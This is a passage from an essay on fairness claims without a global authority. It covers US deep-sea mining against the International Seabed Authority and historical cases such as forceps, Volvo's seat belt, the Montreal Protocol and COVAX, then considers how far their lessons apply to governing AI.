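The United States never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law that Congress had intended as a stopgap until states agreed on a treaty. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, applied for a permit. It later expanded its proposed mining area from 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive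 Order* (2026). Part of that area overlaps with exploration contracts that the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold from the International Seabed Authority (ISA). Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, found that American licences and applications in this part of the Pacific cover about half as much seabed as the ISA has designated for mining. Some of them also overlap with areas reserved for developing countries.

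The United States holds that mining the seabed is a freedom of the high seas, which states may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which issues the permits, adds in *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) that the International Seabed Authority (ISA) regulates only for countries that have joined the treaty. The ISA's head, Carvalho, replies in *Statement on the US Executive Order* (2025) that the ban on unilateral mining binds every state, including those that never ratified the treaty. She also rejects the complaint that the ISA is too slow, arguing that 169 countries have to agree on how to manage something that belongs to everyone.

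Claims of fairness have had little effect on the US government so far. Of the 24,441 comments that NOAA received on its new licensing rule, 24,156 opposed the rule or deep-sea mining. Most were copies of a few letters, but 85% of the 1,736 individual submissions were also opposed. NOAA issued the rule anyway in January 2026. Conservation groups have sued over the handling of The Metals Company's application, and Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects an answer by mid-December.

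The White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) makes one small concession by also directing officials to report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits is feasible. Commissioning the report suggests that the government accepts that other countries may have some interest in the minerals, although it doesn't commit the government to any action.

The ISA's strongest remaining means of enforcement is its members' duty not to recognise a company's claim to minerals taken without the ISA's permission. If members enforce this duty, a refinery in a member country could face legal trouble for buying American-licensed nodules. This would work like the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol, but it would not stop the United States from refining the nodules itself, as it plans to do.

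### Forceps and seat belts

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two private decisions in which international bodies had no part. In one, the Chamberlen family kept their obstetric forceps secret by hiding them under surgical drapes while they worked. Without forceps, doctors facing an obstructed birth could try a caesarean section, which was often fatal, or break the mother's pubic bone. The family kept the fees, while mothers and babies elsewhere continued to die of complications that forceps could have relieved.

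Volvo also chose to let others use its three-point seat belt for free after 1959. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that the belt halved the rate of injury in accidents, raised the odds of surviving a serious accident by a third, and has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

That figure measures the value of the seat belt rather than of the open patent, because other manufacturers might have paid for a licence and the patent would have expired in any case. Many drivers also didn't wear seat belts until governments required it, beginning with the Australian state of Victoria in 1970. So Volvo made a fair choice that no authority required, and national laws then greatly increased the good it did.

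Sharing the designs of seat belts and forceps was safe because nobody can do much harm with a copy, but some AI systems are not safe to share.

### What the cases support

This history cannot show whether a claim of fairness exists before an authority does, which meaning (1) denies. Nagel could describe the ozone fund as payment for China's and India's cooperation, the vaccine donations as humanitarian aid, and the payment to Japan as compensation for harm. The 1970 declaration on the seabed is harder for him to explain, because governments declared that mining must benefit all of mankind, including countries that were not poor and had not been harmed. But he could answer that the governments were agreeing to create a claim, or that they were wrong to think it already existed. The cases do disprove the cynical view that talk of fairness is useless without a world authority to back it.

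These cases are much better evidence that claims can be real but unsettled, as in meaning (2). People who agreed that poor countries deserved help with CFCs still had to decide how many extra years to allow them, and chose ten. COVAX distributed its early doses by population, although one could argue for sending more to places with more deaths. A common authority is neither necessary nor sufficient for settling such questions. The ozone negotiators settled theirs by treaty without one, while the ISA, which is such an authority, has not decided in 32 years how to divide the proceeds of mining.

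The cases differ on meaning (3), that nobody has to act fairly until others will. Baruch's plan failed because each superpower wanted security before it gave up its weapons. But the countries that banned CFC spray cans in 1978 did not wait for others to act, nor did Volvo or AstraZeneca. They gave up money or convenience, not their defence. Rich countries that gave boosters to healthy adults also could not claim that acting fairly would have given a rival a dangerous advantage. The excuse that others must act first seems strongest in military competition, but companies and governments have often used it, or a similar one, when they had much less to fear.

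The vaccine record best illustrates meaning (4), in which claims are binding but nobody can fully meet them. COVAX had money for more doses than it could get, and only governments could have made manufacturers change the order of delivery. The ozone fund shows that states can set up a channel for such payments without first creating a regulator. The United States needed no new institution to stop testing in the Marshall Islands or to pay the full award.

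### How far they apply to AI

These four technologies and two inventions are a small, non-random sample. Historians write about the Montreal Protocol because it worked and about the Baruch Plan because so much depended on it. Other cases, such as the eradication of smallpox or the spread of antibiotics, might suggest different lessons. It is also impossible to know what would have happened under a stronger authority. If COVAX had been able to seize doses, for example, governments might have hidden them or paid for fewer factories.

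AI also develops faster. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and another decade or so before most countries had cut their use sharply. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union took three. In his warning about a swarm of AI agents, Amodei gave governments 6 to 12 months. The ozone treaty's members learned from their mistakes and added the fund, but institutions governing AI may not have time to make similar corrections.

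The number of parties also matters, though its effect is not always the same. Chesterman discusses the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to gene-splicing experiments after a voluntary moratorium. Nearly all of them worked for public institutions, and one meeting could bring most of the leading researchers together. He thinks such norms are much harder to monitor in AI because the field is competitive. That is true of AI research as a whole, but frontier AI companies are about as few as the main producers of CFCs were.

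AI differs most from these earlier technologies in how easily it can be copied. A country that wanted a bomb needed uranium or plutonium, and one that wanted vaccines needed factories and trained staff. Anyone with enough computers can run a published AI model the same day. This makes sharing the benefits far cheaper than it was for COVAX, and withdrawing a dangerous system far harder than withdrawing CFCs was. Training the most capable systems still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and restrict much as they do uranium. An authority modelled on the nuclear one would therefore have some control over who builds such a system, but once somebody had published the weights, it would have almost no control over who uses it.
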